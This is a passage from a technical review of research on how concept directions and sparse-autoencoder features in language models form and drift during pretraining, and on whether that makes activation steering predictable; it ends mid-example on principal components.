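# Do concept representations in language models stabilise with training, and does that make steering predictable?

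## Concept directions, steering, and the meanings of "stable" and "predictable"

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs. The operator chooses a vector (a list of numbers) to represent a concept such as honesty, anger or refusal, and adds it to the numbers the model computes partway through its network. This leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged, and the effect ends when the operator stops adding the vector. Steering is one of a family of methods called representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on these methods and lists reliability among their open problems.

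A developer may want a steering vector that makes a model more honest, or less willing to help with an attack. Such a vector is useful for safety or control only if the developer can predict what it will do, including on requests that nobody has tried. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, wrote of steering methods in general that "we cannot reliably predict their effects".

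One possible explanation is that the model has not finished learning what the vector represents. A model starts with random weights, and concept directions form during training. If those directions then settle, steering might become stronger, more consistent across inputs and easier to forecast. Testing this idea requires clear definitions, because researchers use "stable" for at least four different quantities and "predictable" for about as many.

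### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the running vector for a token, combines it with information from earlier tokens, and adds the result back to the vector. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the 32-layer chat model from Meta that Braun (2026) studied in the Tübingen master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, each activation has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities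 for the next token.

An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a concept direction is an arrow in that space. Researchers compare two arrows by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their lengths. In so many dimensions, two random arrows are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.016 above or below zero. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, even though the angle is about 73 degrees.

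Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space. The idea goes back to word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025. A substantial share of the papers they classified assume the hypothesis without testing it.

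The survey separates a strong version (models represent all features as directions) from a weak one (they represent some features that way). Counterexamples can refute the strong version. The weak version is much harder to refute but also less useful, because success with one concept in one model is weak evidence about other concepts or models. A causal version makes one claim about measurement, that a probe (a simple classifier) can read the concept from activations, and another about intervention, that adding a vector can change the concept. There is a proof that these claims coincide under a suitable way of measuring angles, but it covers only the last layer before the output. In the middle layers, where steering of traits such as sentiment tends to work best, a direction may still be poor for steering a concept even if it reads that concept accurately.

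The exceptions are well documented. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) shows that language models place the days of the week around a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in almost the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday, so adding the same vector cannot move every day to the next. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) relays the reply that a circle lies in a plane, which is still linear in the mathematical sense, and that existing tools should find it with slight changes. This reply preserves much of the hypothesis but does not support steering with a single vector. Refusal and truthfulness, two common targets of steering, may also take up several dimensions, according to work cited in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026).

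How the researcher defines the concept matters too. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when they sorted stones into black and white, but 99 per cent when they sorted them into the player's own stones and the opponent's.

A direction can also change its meaning within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. The separation remained for general science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, so that false answers lay further along the "factual" direction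 than true ones. Steering along a direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so context can change what a direction represents even without further training.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering can work without the hypothesis holding everywhere, as long as approximately linear structure is widespread and stable enough to support reliable intervention. This seems the right standard, but it replaces a question about geometry with one about how stable the structure must be for a given purpose.

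### How to build and apply a steering vector

The usual recipe begins with contrasting examples. One question in Braun's data offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, as options labelled A and B. The researcher makes two copies of the text, one ending with the letter of the impatient answer and one ending with the letter of the patient answer, and runs the model on both. At a chosen layer the researcher records the activation at that final letter. After a few hundred such questions there are two sets of activations: h⁺ for examples with the concept and h⁻ for examples without it. The steering vector is the difference in means:

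v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

With paired examples, this equals the average of the individual differences. Whatever the two copies of a question share cancels out, leaving what separates them on average, which can include things the researcher did not want. If the impatient answer always carried the letter B, the vector would partly represent "B". Tan, Chanin and colleagues randomised the letters for this reason (*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, 2024).

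Contamination can also come from inside the model. Networks appear to store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap, which is called superposition. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, point out that a direction computed from a limited sample may therefore pick up other concepts that occur alongside the target, even if the target itself has a good direction.

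To steer, the operator adds the vector to the activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + c · μ · v/|v|

Here v/|v| is the steering vector scaled to length 1, μ is the usual length of an activation at that layer, and c is the steering strength. If activations are typically 50 units long, a strength of 0.1 moves each of them 5 units, and a strength of −0.1 moves them 5 units the other way. Many studies leave out the rescaling and add a plain multiple of v, so a multiplier of 1 moves activations by a different amount for each concept and layer. Tan and colleagues used multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 at a single layer, while She and colleagues used a factor of 40 at ten layers at once. We can't tell which group steered more strongly without knowing the lengths of the vectors and activations.

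Every variant applies the same shift to all inputs, regardless of the prompt or where the activation already lies. Braun thinks this is a likely source of problems, because one fixed shift may be too simple an approximation of how the model represents a behaviour.

Some researchers find directions by methods other than difference in means. She and colleagues take the axis along which the paired differences vary most (their first principal component), and Lampinen and colleagues use the weights of a probe. Both methods still need examples that the researcher has sorted by concept.

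A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no such sorting. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active parts. For an activation x, it first computes a number for each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The SAE then rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its number f_i(x). In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), training keeps both the squared error of the rebuilt activation and a penalty on the feature numbers low. The penalty leaves only a few of these numbers above zero for any token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The feature's direction can serve as a steering vector. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic increased the activity of a Golden Gate Bridge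 feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. But researchers don't choose which features an SAE learns, and there may be no single feature that corresponds to honesty.

### Propensity and steerability

Tan and colleagues measure the effect of steering on multiple-choice questions that played no part in computing the vector. Their basic quantity is the propensity, the logit of the target answer minus the logit of its opposite:

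m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

A positive propensity means the target answer is the more probable of the two. They compute propensity at seven steering strengths and fit a straight line through the results. The steerability is the slope of that line, or how much propensity changes per unit of strength.

Suppose a researcher steers two inputs at strengths of −1, 0 and 1.

| | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Slope |
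|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Input B | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Without steering, the model gives the target answer a probability of about 55 per cent on both inputs, counting only the two options. At strength 1, the probability rises to 71 per cent on input A and falls to 45 per cent on input B. Input B is anti-steerable, meaning that the vector moves behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended. A researcher who looked only at the mean, in the bottom row, would conclude that the vector works but is weak, and might reasonably increase the strength. If the lines stayed straight, strength 2 would raise the mean to 0.5 but lower input B to −0.6.

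The slope can also miss effects of steering. If propensity were 0 at strength −1, 0.8 without steering and 0 at strength 1, the fitted slope would be zero, even though steering in either direction lowered propensity by 0.8. Multiple-choice logits also measure only a narrow part of behaviour. Bhattarai and Alhanai, who use the same measure, cite evidence that it generally correlates with what models write in free text, but they did not test whether steering made that text less fluent.

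### Four meanings of "stable"

Training stability is how similar a concept direction stays during training. To measure it, researchers compute the direction separately at two checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and take the cosine between the two results. She et al. compared checkpoints 15,000 training steps apart. With SAE features, it is hard to know which feature at one checkpoint corresponds to which at the next. Xu et al. addressed this by initialising each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's trained SAE.

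A concept direction can change greatly over training even if its cosine similarity between neighbouring checkpoints is always 0.99. That value allows a turn of about 8 degrees, and eleven such turns the same way would leave the final direction almost perpendicular to the first. A low cosine also doesn't necessarily mean that steering has become less effective. If all of a model's directions turned together, a vector computed from an earlier checkpoint would stop working, but one computed from the current checkpoint could work as well as the old one did.

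Extraction stability is how similar a concept's vectors are when the model stays fixed and the data used to extract them varies. Two researchers who use different samples, or phrase their prompts differently, may get different vectors for the same concept. Braun compared seven types of prompt and found that they gave clearly distinct directions for the same behaviour, but the vectors performed about equally well overall. Low extraction stability therefore doesn't prove that a vector is bad.

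SAEs have a version of the same problem, because the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights affects which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small language model, resembled each other less when they had more features, and more when the SAEs, rather than the language model, were trained for longer. The threshold for a match between two features is usually a cosine similarity of 0.7, but papers differ in how they use matches to measure stability. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of features with a match in one other SAE. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a feature as stable only if it has a match in every other seed, and excludes features with a match in some seeds but not all from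 the analysis. The two papers' percentages of "stable features" are therefore not comparable.

Directional agreement is the average cosine, within a single set of example pairs, between the steering vector and each pair's difference in activations. A vector can have high extraction stability but low directional agreement. For example, if activations had only two dimensions, and half of the pairs differed by (1, 2) and half by (1, −2), any large sample would give a mean difference close to (1, 0), so the steering vector would hardly change from sample to sample. But each pair's difference would have a cosine of only 0.45 with that vector, and the two groups would point mostly away from each other.

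Geometric stability is a property of a whole set of activations and can be measured without specifying a concept. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) runs a model on many inputs and splits the coordinates of the resulting vectors into two random halves. Raju then computes the distance between every pair of inputs within each half, correlates the rankings of these distances across the two halves, and averages the correlation over 30 random splits. A score near 1 means that both halves rank the pairs of inputs by similarity in nearly the same order.

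The score depends on the coordinates as well as the arrangement of the points. When Raju rotated one representation onto its main axes of variation, the score fell from 0.903 to near zero, although rotation leaves every distance between the full vectors unchanged. Whether a rotated representation counts as the same one is a matter of definition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. A supervised variant of the score in *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) accounts for the concept by comparing the distances with labels for the inputs. The two variants can give different results, since a model's activations may be consistent with one another but poorly organised for the concept being steered.

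### Four meanings of "predictable"

In the least demanding sense, steering is predictable if we can use a vector's mean slope on one batch of inputs to predict its mean slope on another batch of the same kind. We can do this while knowing almost nothing about how the vector will affect any single input. Suppose half of all inputs behave like input A above and half like input B. Testing 400 of them would give the mean slope of 0.15 to within about 0.05, but the chance of a reversal on the next input would still be one in two.

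Users of the model encounter the spread across inputs. Low spread is close to what Ostermann and colleagues call reliability, which they define as stable behaviour under repeated trials and varied inputs, with low variance when inputs are similar. A vector with a small mean slope and little spread may be more useful than one with a large mean slope and frequent reversals, especially if each reversal is a safety failure.

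How the effect changes with steering strength is a separate question. Ideally, doubling the strength would double the effect. Braun describes a weaker condition, that the expression of a feature changes steadily with distance along its direction, and treats it as a further property that a direction may or may not have. Braun also notes that the effect may level off beyond some limit. Large strengths can also degrade the text. If inputs need very different strengths, any single setting will be too weak for some and too strong for others.

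In the most ambitious sense, "predictable" means that a researcher can forecast how steering will turn out from unsteered activations, for example from how well the vector separates the two sets of examples. Bhattarai and Alhanai split each dataset in half, using one half to compute the vector and the forecast and the other to test steering, so that the forecast is not tested on the data used to make it. The usefulness of such a forecast depends on what it predicts. A measure that ranks concepts from most to least steerable can help a developer decide which vectors to try, but it cannot identify input B.

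### The hypothesis as a chain

The idea that training makes steering predictable depends on three linked claims. The first is that training makes concept directions stable. The second is that stable directions are cleaner, meaning they separate examples with the concept from examples without it and encode little else. The third is that cleaner directions steer more consistently across inputs.

She and colleagues come closest to covering the whole chain from training to concept representations to steering. They report that concepts become easier to separate with a linear boundary as pretraining goes on, and that this correlates strongly with the emergence of steerability. But many things improve during training, and two quantities that both rise with the number of training steps will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Bhattarai and Alhanai find a link between separation and steerability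 in finished models, where training time cannot explain it, but they too warn that a third factor may explain both.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. Directions might keep turning long after the model has learned the concept. Xu and colleagues report something similar for SAE features, which kept drifting after their meanings had formed. A direction might also settle but still mix concepts. If honest text in the training data is usually polite as well, the model could arrive at a stable mixture of honesty and politeness, and there would be no reason to expect more training on the same data to separate them. Or a direction might isolate one concept on the examples used to compute it and still steer inconsistently, as the conversations studied by Lampinen and colleagues suggest, because it is applied to inputs from a different source.

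Even if the whole chain held, steering would only be consistent across inputs. Predicting its effect also requires a measurement, taken before steering, that shows whether a given direction is one of the clean ones. A full test would follow the same concepts through the same checkpoints and record the direction, its separation and the slope on every input at each one. Such data are scarce, partly because, as She and colleagues observe, most steering research has looked only at fully trained models.

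## How features form and settle during pretraining

Researchers don't need to steer a model to test whether training makes its concept directions stable. They look for these directions in checkpoints from one pretraining run and follow them from the random starting weights to the finished model. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of open models with 154 published checkpoints per model, from step 0 to step 143,000. Most developers publish only the final weights, so the evidence below comes from models with about seven billion parameters or fewer.

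### Matching features across checkpoints

Two checkpoints may represent the same concept in different coordinates. This is because rotating the residual stream does not change a model's outputs if the weights that write to it and read from it rotate to match.

A single training step changes an activation only slightly. Xu and colleagues bound the change at ηLG, where η is the learning rate, G is the largest gradient, and L is the most an activation can change per unit of change in the weights. But thousands of steps may separate two checkpoints, so the total change can be much larger.

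Feature 500 in one SAE does not correspond to feature 500 in another trained from scratch. Xu and colleagues keep the numbering consistent with warm starts, in which each SAE starts from the directions learned by the previous one. For Pythia-410M, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 or 15 million. This takes little compute, but it biases the results towards continuity, because an SAE may go on using old directions after the model has moved away from them. The method can also fail when activations change abruptly. Early in the training of one small GPT-2 model, activations for unrelated text came to point in almost the same direction, and tracking became unreliable around that time.

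Another solution is to train one dictionary on several checkpoints at once, using a variant of the SAE called a crosscoder. For a given token, each feature has one activity value shared by all checkpoints, but a separate direction for each checkpoint. A feature that emerges during training has a direction of almost zero length in early checkpoints and a longer one in later checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses this method to follow grammatical concepts, and finds that features specific to one token or one language are gradually replaced by more universal ones. But sharing activity values largely forces each feature to respond to the same inputs at every checkpoint, so the method is poorly suited to testing whether a feature's meaning settles before its direction does.

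Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, train a separate SAE at every checkpoint and match features by what they fire on. To compare two checkpoints, they run both on the same 20,000 token positions and correlate the activity of every feature in one SAE with that of every feature in the other. An algorithm picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and they discard pairs below 0.5. This method doesn't depend on either checkpoint's coordinates, but it can only match features that both SAEs have found.

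### Directions drift after meanings have formed

Xu and colleagues separate token-level features, which respond to one word such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to a range of related text. One concept-level feature responds to both "authentication" and the code fragment "getRole()". To see when a feature forms, they take the 25 tokens in context that activate it most at the end of training and run the same text through earlier checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they compute the average cosine similarity between the 25 tokens' activations and subtract the average for randomly chosen tokens.

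Token-level features score high from step 0, because even a random network receives the same input vector each time the same word appears. Concept-level features start low, rise gradually and level off. Features can also narrow in meaning. A feature for the word "firm" first responded to both "hold firm" and "oil firm", but by the end of training its strongest examples all referred to companies.

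Xu and colleagues found that features' directions kept changing after their meanings had stabilised. They compared each feature's direction at every checkpoint with its final direction. The cosine similarity started low, rose through the middle of training and flattened near the end. The pattern held in Pythia models from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters and, apart from the early disruption, in two GPT-2 models. The paper plots the drift as paths but does not give a typical angle, so it is hard to say how much it would matter for steering.

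Features learned early might use up the SAE's capacity and shape everything found afterwards. Xu and colleagues checked this by running the procedure backwards, from the final SAE to the first, and got a similar pattern. This check does not rule out an effect from the extra training each SAE in the series receives, which might move its directions even if the language model did not change. Continuing to train an SAE on one fixed checkpoint would show how much of the drift comes from this extra training.

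### Early function and late direction

Stecher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using the opposite approach. They trained SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at each of seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). They count a feature as "born" when it becomes active without a match at the previous checkpoint. They report that the rate of births per training step falls about 40-fold in the first 1 per cent of training, and about another 10-fold over the rest.

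Feature births become rarer after the first 1,000 steps, but the 40-fold figure probably overstates the change. The first interval between checkpoints is 1,000 steps long and the next is 9,000, so dividing by the number of steps alone accounts for a factor of nine. The study counts births by the number of tokens on which new features fire, and by that count, births per interval fell about 8-fold in the smaller model and 5-fold in the larger one. It would also miss any feature that appeared and vanished between two distant checkpoints.

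Stecher and colleagues call a feature a persistent carrier if it is present in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger, of which 73 per cent and 59 per cent respectively already existed at step 1,000. The definition favours early features, since one that first appears after step 40,000 cannot qualify. When they required presence at all six checkpoints, every carrier necessarily dated from step 1,000.

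Their main finding is that each carrier's function (the pattern of tokens it fires on) took shape before its direction (the vector the SAE adds to the rebuilt activation when it fires). At step 1,000, the carriers' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final patterns, but their directions were close to random relative to their final ones. The directions then converged over the remaining 99 per cent of training.

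The matching method contributes to this result. It counts two features as the same only if their firing patterns agree, so a feature that kept its direction but changed its function would be recorded as one feature disappearing and another appearing. Xu and colleagues' method favours continuity of direction, yet they still saw directions move after meanings had formed. Because the two methods have opposite biases, their agreement is better evidence than either study alone.

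To test whether the late movement matters, Stecher and colleagues ran the finished model with SAE reconstructions in place of its activations. They then reset each carrier's direction to what it was at step 1,000 and changed nothing else.

| Change to the carriers in the finished model | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Restore directions from step 1,000 | 0.96 nats | 0.61 nats |
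| Remove the carriers | 0.90 nats | 0.52 nats |
| Restore encoder weights from step 1,000 | 0.58 nats | 0.44 nats |

Nats measure prediction error, and a rise of 0.96 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 2.6 times less probability on average. The old directions were no better than having no carriers at all, and slightly worse in the larger model. The encoder weights determine when a feature fires, but they are also a direction in activation space, so restoring them also tests a change of coordinates. In the smaller model, 14 of the 51 carriers did not exist at step 1,000, and the paper does not explain what replaced their directions.

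This implies that a steering vector extracted at step 1,000 would probably fail on the finished model, though it might still work on the model at step 1,000.

It is also weak evidence about concepts like honesty. Nineteen of the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M respond mainly to junk text, such as the symbol that replaces an unreadable character. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which respond to things such as word endings and sentence openers like "However", raised it by 0.001 nats. The large increase in loss from restoring old directions may therefore come mostly from features that nobody would want to steer.

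Stecher and colleagues also tried to use firing patterns at step 1,000 to predict which features would become carriers. Given one future carrier and one other feature, their classifier ranked the carrier higher about four times in five. But only 1.2 per cent of the features were future carriers, so the classifier was less useful for picking them out than this result suggests. In the smaller model, four of the 37 features it rated most likely became carriers.

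Features in the last layer studied in Pythia-160M did not settle. The number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. The layer's activations came to vary along far fewer dimensions, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. An SAE trained on ten times as much data found 38 active features at the end of training instead of 37, so a lack of SAE training does not explain the collapse. The model's overall loss kept falling throughout, so evidently a falling loss does not rule out a reorganisation of representations more than halfway through pretraining.

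### Instability in the SAEs themselves

An unmatched feature may reflect a change in the language model, or only a difference between two SAEs. SAEs trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Since the activations were the same, all of that disagreement came from the SAEs.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports how much the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds depends on their settings. It compares SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with three seeds and different limits on the number of active features per token. With 64 active features, 64 per cent of all features recurred in both of the other seeds. The share fell to 56 per cent with 128 and 3 per cent with 256. The amount of SAE training mattered about as much. Among features that could be classified as stable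 or unstable, 15 per cent were stable after 50 million tokens and 76 per cent after a billion.

Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on far less data: 256,000 tokens according to their main settings, or 128,000 according to an appendix. This is roughly 200 to 400 times less than the smallest amount in the Pythia-70M experiment. Their SAEs also allowed only 32 active features per token, which should help, so the 15 per cent figure doesn't apply directly. Still, some of the births and deaths they count are probably failures to find the same feature twice. Repeat runs with other seeds changed the number of carriers by at most 12 per cent, but they could have found different carriers.

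Some evidence supports matching features by the tokens they fire on. When two SAEs in the Pythia-70M experiment shared a feature, the two versions fired on nearly the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90. The next most similar feature had a correlation of 0.03 or less. However, all of these SAEs were trained on the data in the same order, which probably increased their agreement.

A better test of drift would be to train several SAEs with different random seeds at each checkpoint, and to count a difference between checkpoints as drift only if it is larger than the differences between seeds. Directions computed as a difference in means, such as the persona vectors that researchers have tracked across checkpoints, avoid the problem of seed variation because they don't require an SAE.

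### Exposure to data

So far this section has measured training progress in steps. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) find that how often the relevant text has appeared in training may be a better measure. They studied factual relations, such as that between a country and its largest city, in three open models: OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. The training data for all three are public, so the researchers could count how often each pair of terms appeared together.

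For each relation they tested whether a single linear map could stand in for the model's own computation. If s is the activation for the subject ("France") and o the final activation from which the model produces the object ("Paris"), the approximation is

o ≈ W s + b

They computed W and b from eight examples per relation, using the slope of the model's function at each example. To score the map, they used it to edit one subject's activation so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as that Miles Davis played the guitar. They call the share of successful edits causality. This measure is closer to steering than a probe's accuracy is, because an edit succeeds only if it changes the model's output.

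Causality correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together, compared with 0.66 for subject counts alone and 0.59 for object counts alone. Average causality rose above 0.9 once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The larger models seem to need fewer examples, though three models are too few to establish that.

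The researchers also tested eight OLMo checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. Relations above the threshold at the earliest checkpoint were already very likely to have a good linear map. Suppose the pairs in one relation co-occur 50,000 times over OLMo-7B's training and those in another 2,000 times, both spread evenly. The first relation reaches the threshold after 2 per cent of training and the second only halfway through, so there is no single point at which the model's representations become linear.

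Linear structure becomes reliable at the threshold, though some relations develop it with less exposure. A model can also recall some facts without it. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time, but the causality score was only 44 per cent, and these pairs had co-occurred about 21 times on average. A model may therefore perform well on a concept that has no good linear representation to use for steering.

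If the effect depends on exposure, extra training should help a rare concept only if it brings new examples of that concept. Stecher and colleagues' data loosely fit this. Among features that formed by step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, 43 per cent of those with the broadest firing patterns survived to the end, against 0.6 per cent of those with the narrowest. But both results are correlations. Merullo and colleagues did not train models on altered data to test whether adding co-occurrences creates linear structure, and they left non-factual relations for later work. It is also unclear what to count for honesty, since text can show it without using the word.

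### The output layer learns on its own schedule

A concept can be present in a model's activations before it affects the model's answers. The output layer holds one vector w for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is the dot product h · w with the final activation h. Training changes both. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write the change in a logit between two checkpoints as

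Δlogit = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the activation, the second from the output layer, and the third from both changing together. The logits alone can't show which term was responsible.

He et al. fitted a crosscoder to the output-layer weights of Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. In all three, the output layer reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training. By step 1,000 in the smallest model, a probe could identify 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the output vectors. Using the same analysis on OLMo-2-7B, they found the largest change at 1 to 3 per cent of training, but that peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

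The activations encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before the model's answers reflected it. One task tested whether the model preferred "are" to "is" after a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet". At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could identify the subject's number from the final activation with nearly perfect accuracy, but the model's own answers were still at chance. Answers computed from the same activation with the output layer of any other intermediate checkpoint were also at chance.

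The experiment also shows that the correspondence problem is hard to solve. Using the finished output layer to read Pythia-1B's activations from step 1,000 raised accuracy on this task from 80 to 92.5 per cent. But when that layer was first rotated to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent. The rotation that gives the best overall match may spoil the one distinction the task tests, so correcting for a change of coordinates can mislead.

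Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey other cases in which internal structure forms before the behaviour it supports, including attention patterns that follow grammar. They caution that almost all of this evidence is retrospective, because researchers first identify a mechanism in the finished model and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. They also report that representations develop similarly in most training runs with different seeds, although a few runs diverge substantially.

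The output layer matters for steering because propensity is a difference between two logits. Suppose an operator adds a vector v to the final activation, just before the output layer. The propensity changes by

v · (w⁺ − w⁻)

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the output vectors of the target answer and its opposite. If v is perpendicular to their difference, the steerability is zero, even if v represents the concept perfectly. Later layers can transform a vector added earlier in the network, but its effect still has to pass through the output layer to reach the answer.

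He and colleagues showed that training settings can shift this timing. They trained models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the output layer. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the number of steps before the output layer's features typically peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32, and the models' answers caught up with their activations sooner. The final losses differed by less than 0.06 nats. Steering measured through answers could likewise seem to start working earlier in one training run than in another, even if the concept direction formed at the same step in both.

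## When steering begins to work during pretraining

If stable directions make steering work, steering should have little effect while a model's concept directions are still moving and a strong effect once they stop. Two research groups have steered a long series of pretraining checkpoints, and their results differ widely on when steering begins to work. She and colleagues studied Crystal, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on text and code, and found that anger became steerable only about 68 per cent of the way through the training steps they studied. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports working steering vectors for traits such as evil in OLMo-3-7B after 0.22 per cent of pretraining.

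Neither result fits the hypothesis well. Steering began to work in Crystal at about the time the direction changed abruptly. In OLMo-3, steering worked while the direction was still very different from the final direction.

### Late onset in Crystal

A model fresh from pretraining continues text instead of replying to it. When She and colleagues sent such a model an insult, it wrote about a band from New Zealand. They therefore fine-tuned every checkpoint briefly on dialogue before testing it. A fine-tuned model replied as a chatbot, but thanked the user for the compliment. Fine-tuning raised scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, by at most 2.7 percentage points. It's unclear how brief the fine-tuning was. She and colleagues describe using a tenth of the dialogue data, which would be about 46 million tokens, but the settings they list come to about half a million.

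They then applied a procedure they call the Intervention Detector (ID) to each checkpoint:

1. ChatGPT writes 1,500 short scenarios, each evoking one emotion, and the researchers draw 256 pairs. For happiness, one half of a pair might be a compliment from a friend and the other half a stranger pushing into a queue. Each text ends by asking for the intensity of the emotion.
2. The researchers record the activation at the last token of each text, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and rescale the differences.
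3. They take the axis along which these differences vary most (the first principal component) as the steering vector v for that layer.
4. They run new scenarios through the model and compute the ID score, h · v, for each activation h.

Steering a checkpoint means adding v, multiplied by a fixed number, at the ten highest layers. ChatGPT then rates the emotion in the reply. CrystalChat is the finished chat model, and every rating prompt includes its steered reply as an example of a score of 10.

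Steering towards anger had no notable effect until 68 per cent of the way through training, after which the effect grew rapidly. The ID scores for anger changed at a similar time. They looked like noise at every layer before 48 per cent and exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers after 68 per cent. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. The model could express anger when prompted to well before the steering vector could induce it.

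This gap between expressing an emotion and being steerable towards it is plausible, since finished models show something similar. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that some concepts are present in a model's middle layers but do not respond to steering there, because their directions do not line up with the output. She et al. explain the gap by proposing that a concept must become linearly separable before the model can be steered towards it, which agrees with what Bhattarai and Alhanai found in finished models.

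She and colleagues also steered towards correct answers on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Here each pair was a question with a right answer and the same question with a wrong one. Steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at late ones. They searched the ID scores for an early sign of this change and chose the largest jump in score from one layer to the next.

| Question set | Point in training when steering first helped | Point with the largest jump in ID score |
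|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 65% | 63% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 90% | 93% |
| ARC-Easy (science exams) | 98% | 100% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science exams) | 99% | 99% |

The two columns are close, but the jump would be hard to use for forecasting. A developer can't know which jump is the largest until training is over, and on two of the four sets the largest jump came after steering had started to help. The differences between the columns are smaller than the gap between most checkpoints, which is about 7 per cent of training.

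She and colleagues compared each emotion's vector across checkpoints at layer 28 of 32 and found that emotions became steerable near a sudden drop in cosine similarity. Emotions that became steerable earlier also tended to show the drop earlier. Steering therefore began to work around the time the measured direction changed, rather than after a period of stability.

### Why a principal component can jump

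A gradual change in the model could produce this sudden drop. Suppose the activation differences have only two coordinates, the first for the concept and the second for something irrelevant that varies between scenarios, such as their topic. At an early checkpoint, half of the pairs differ by (1, 3) and half by (1, −3). The difference in means is (1, 0), the concept direction. But the differences vary more along the second coordinate, so the first principal component is (0, 1), the topic direction.

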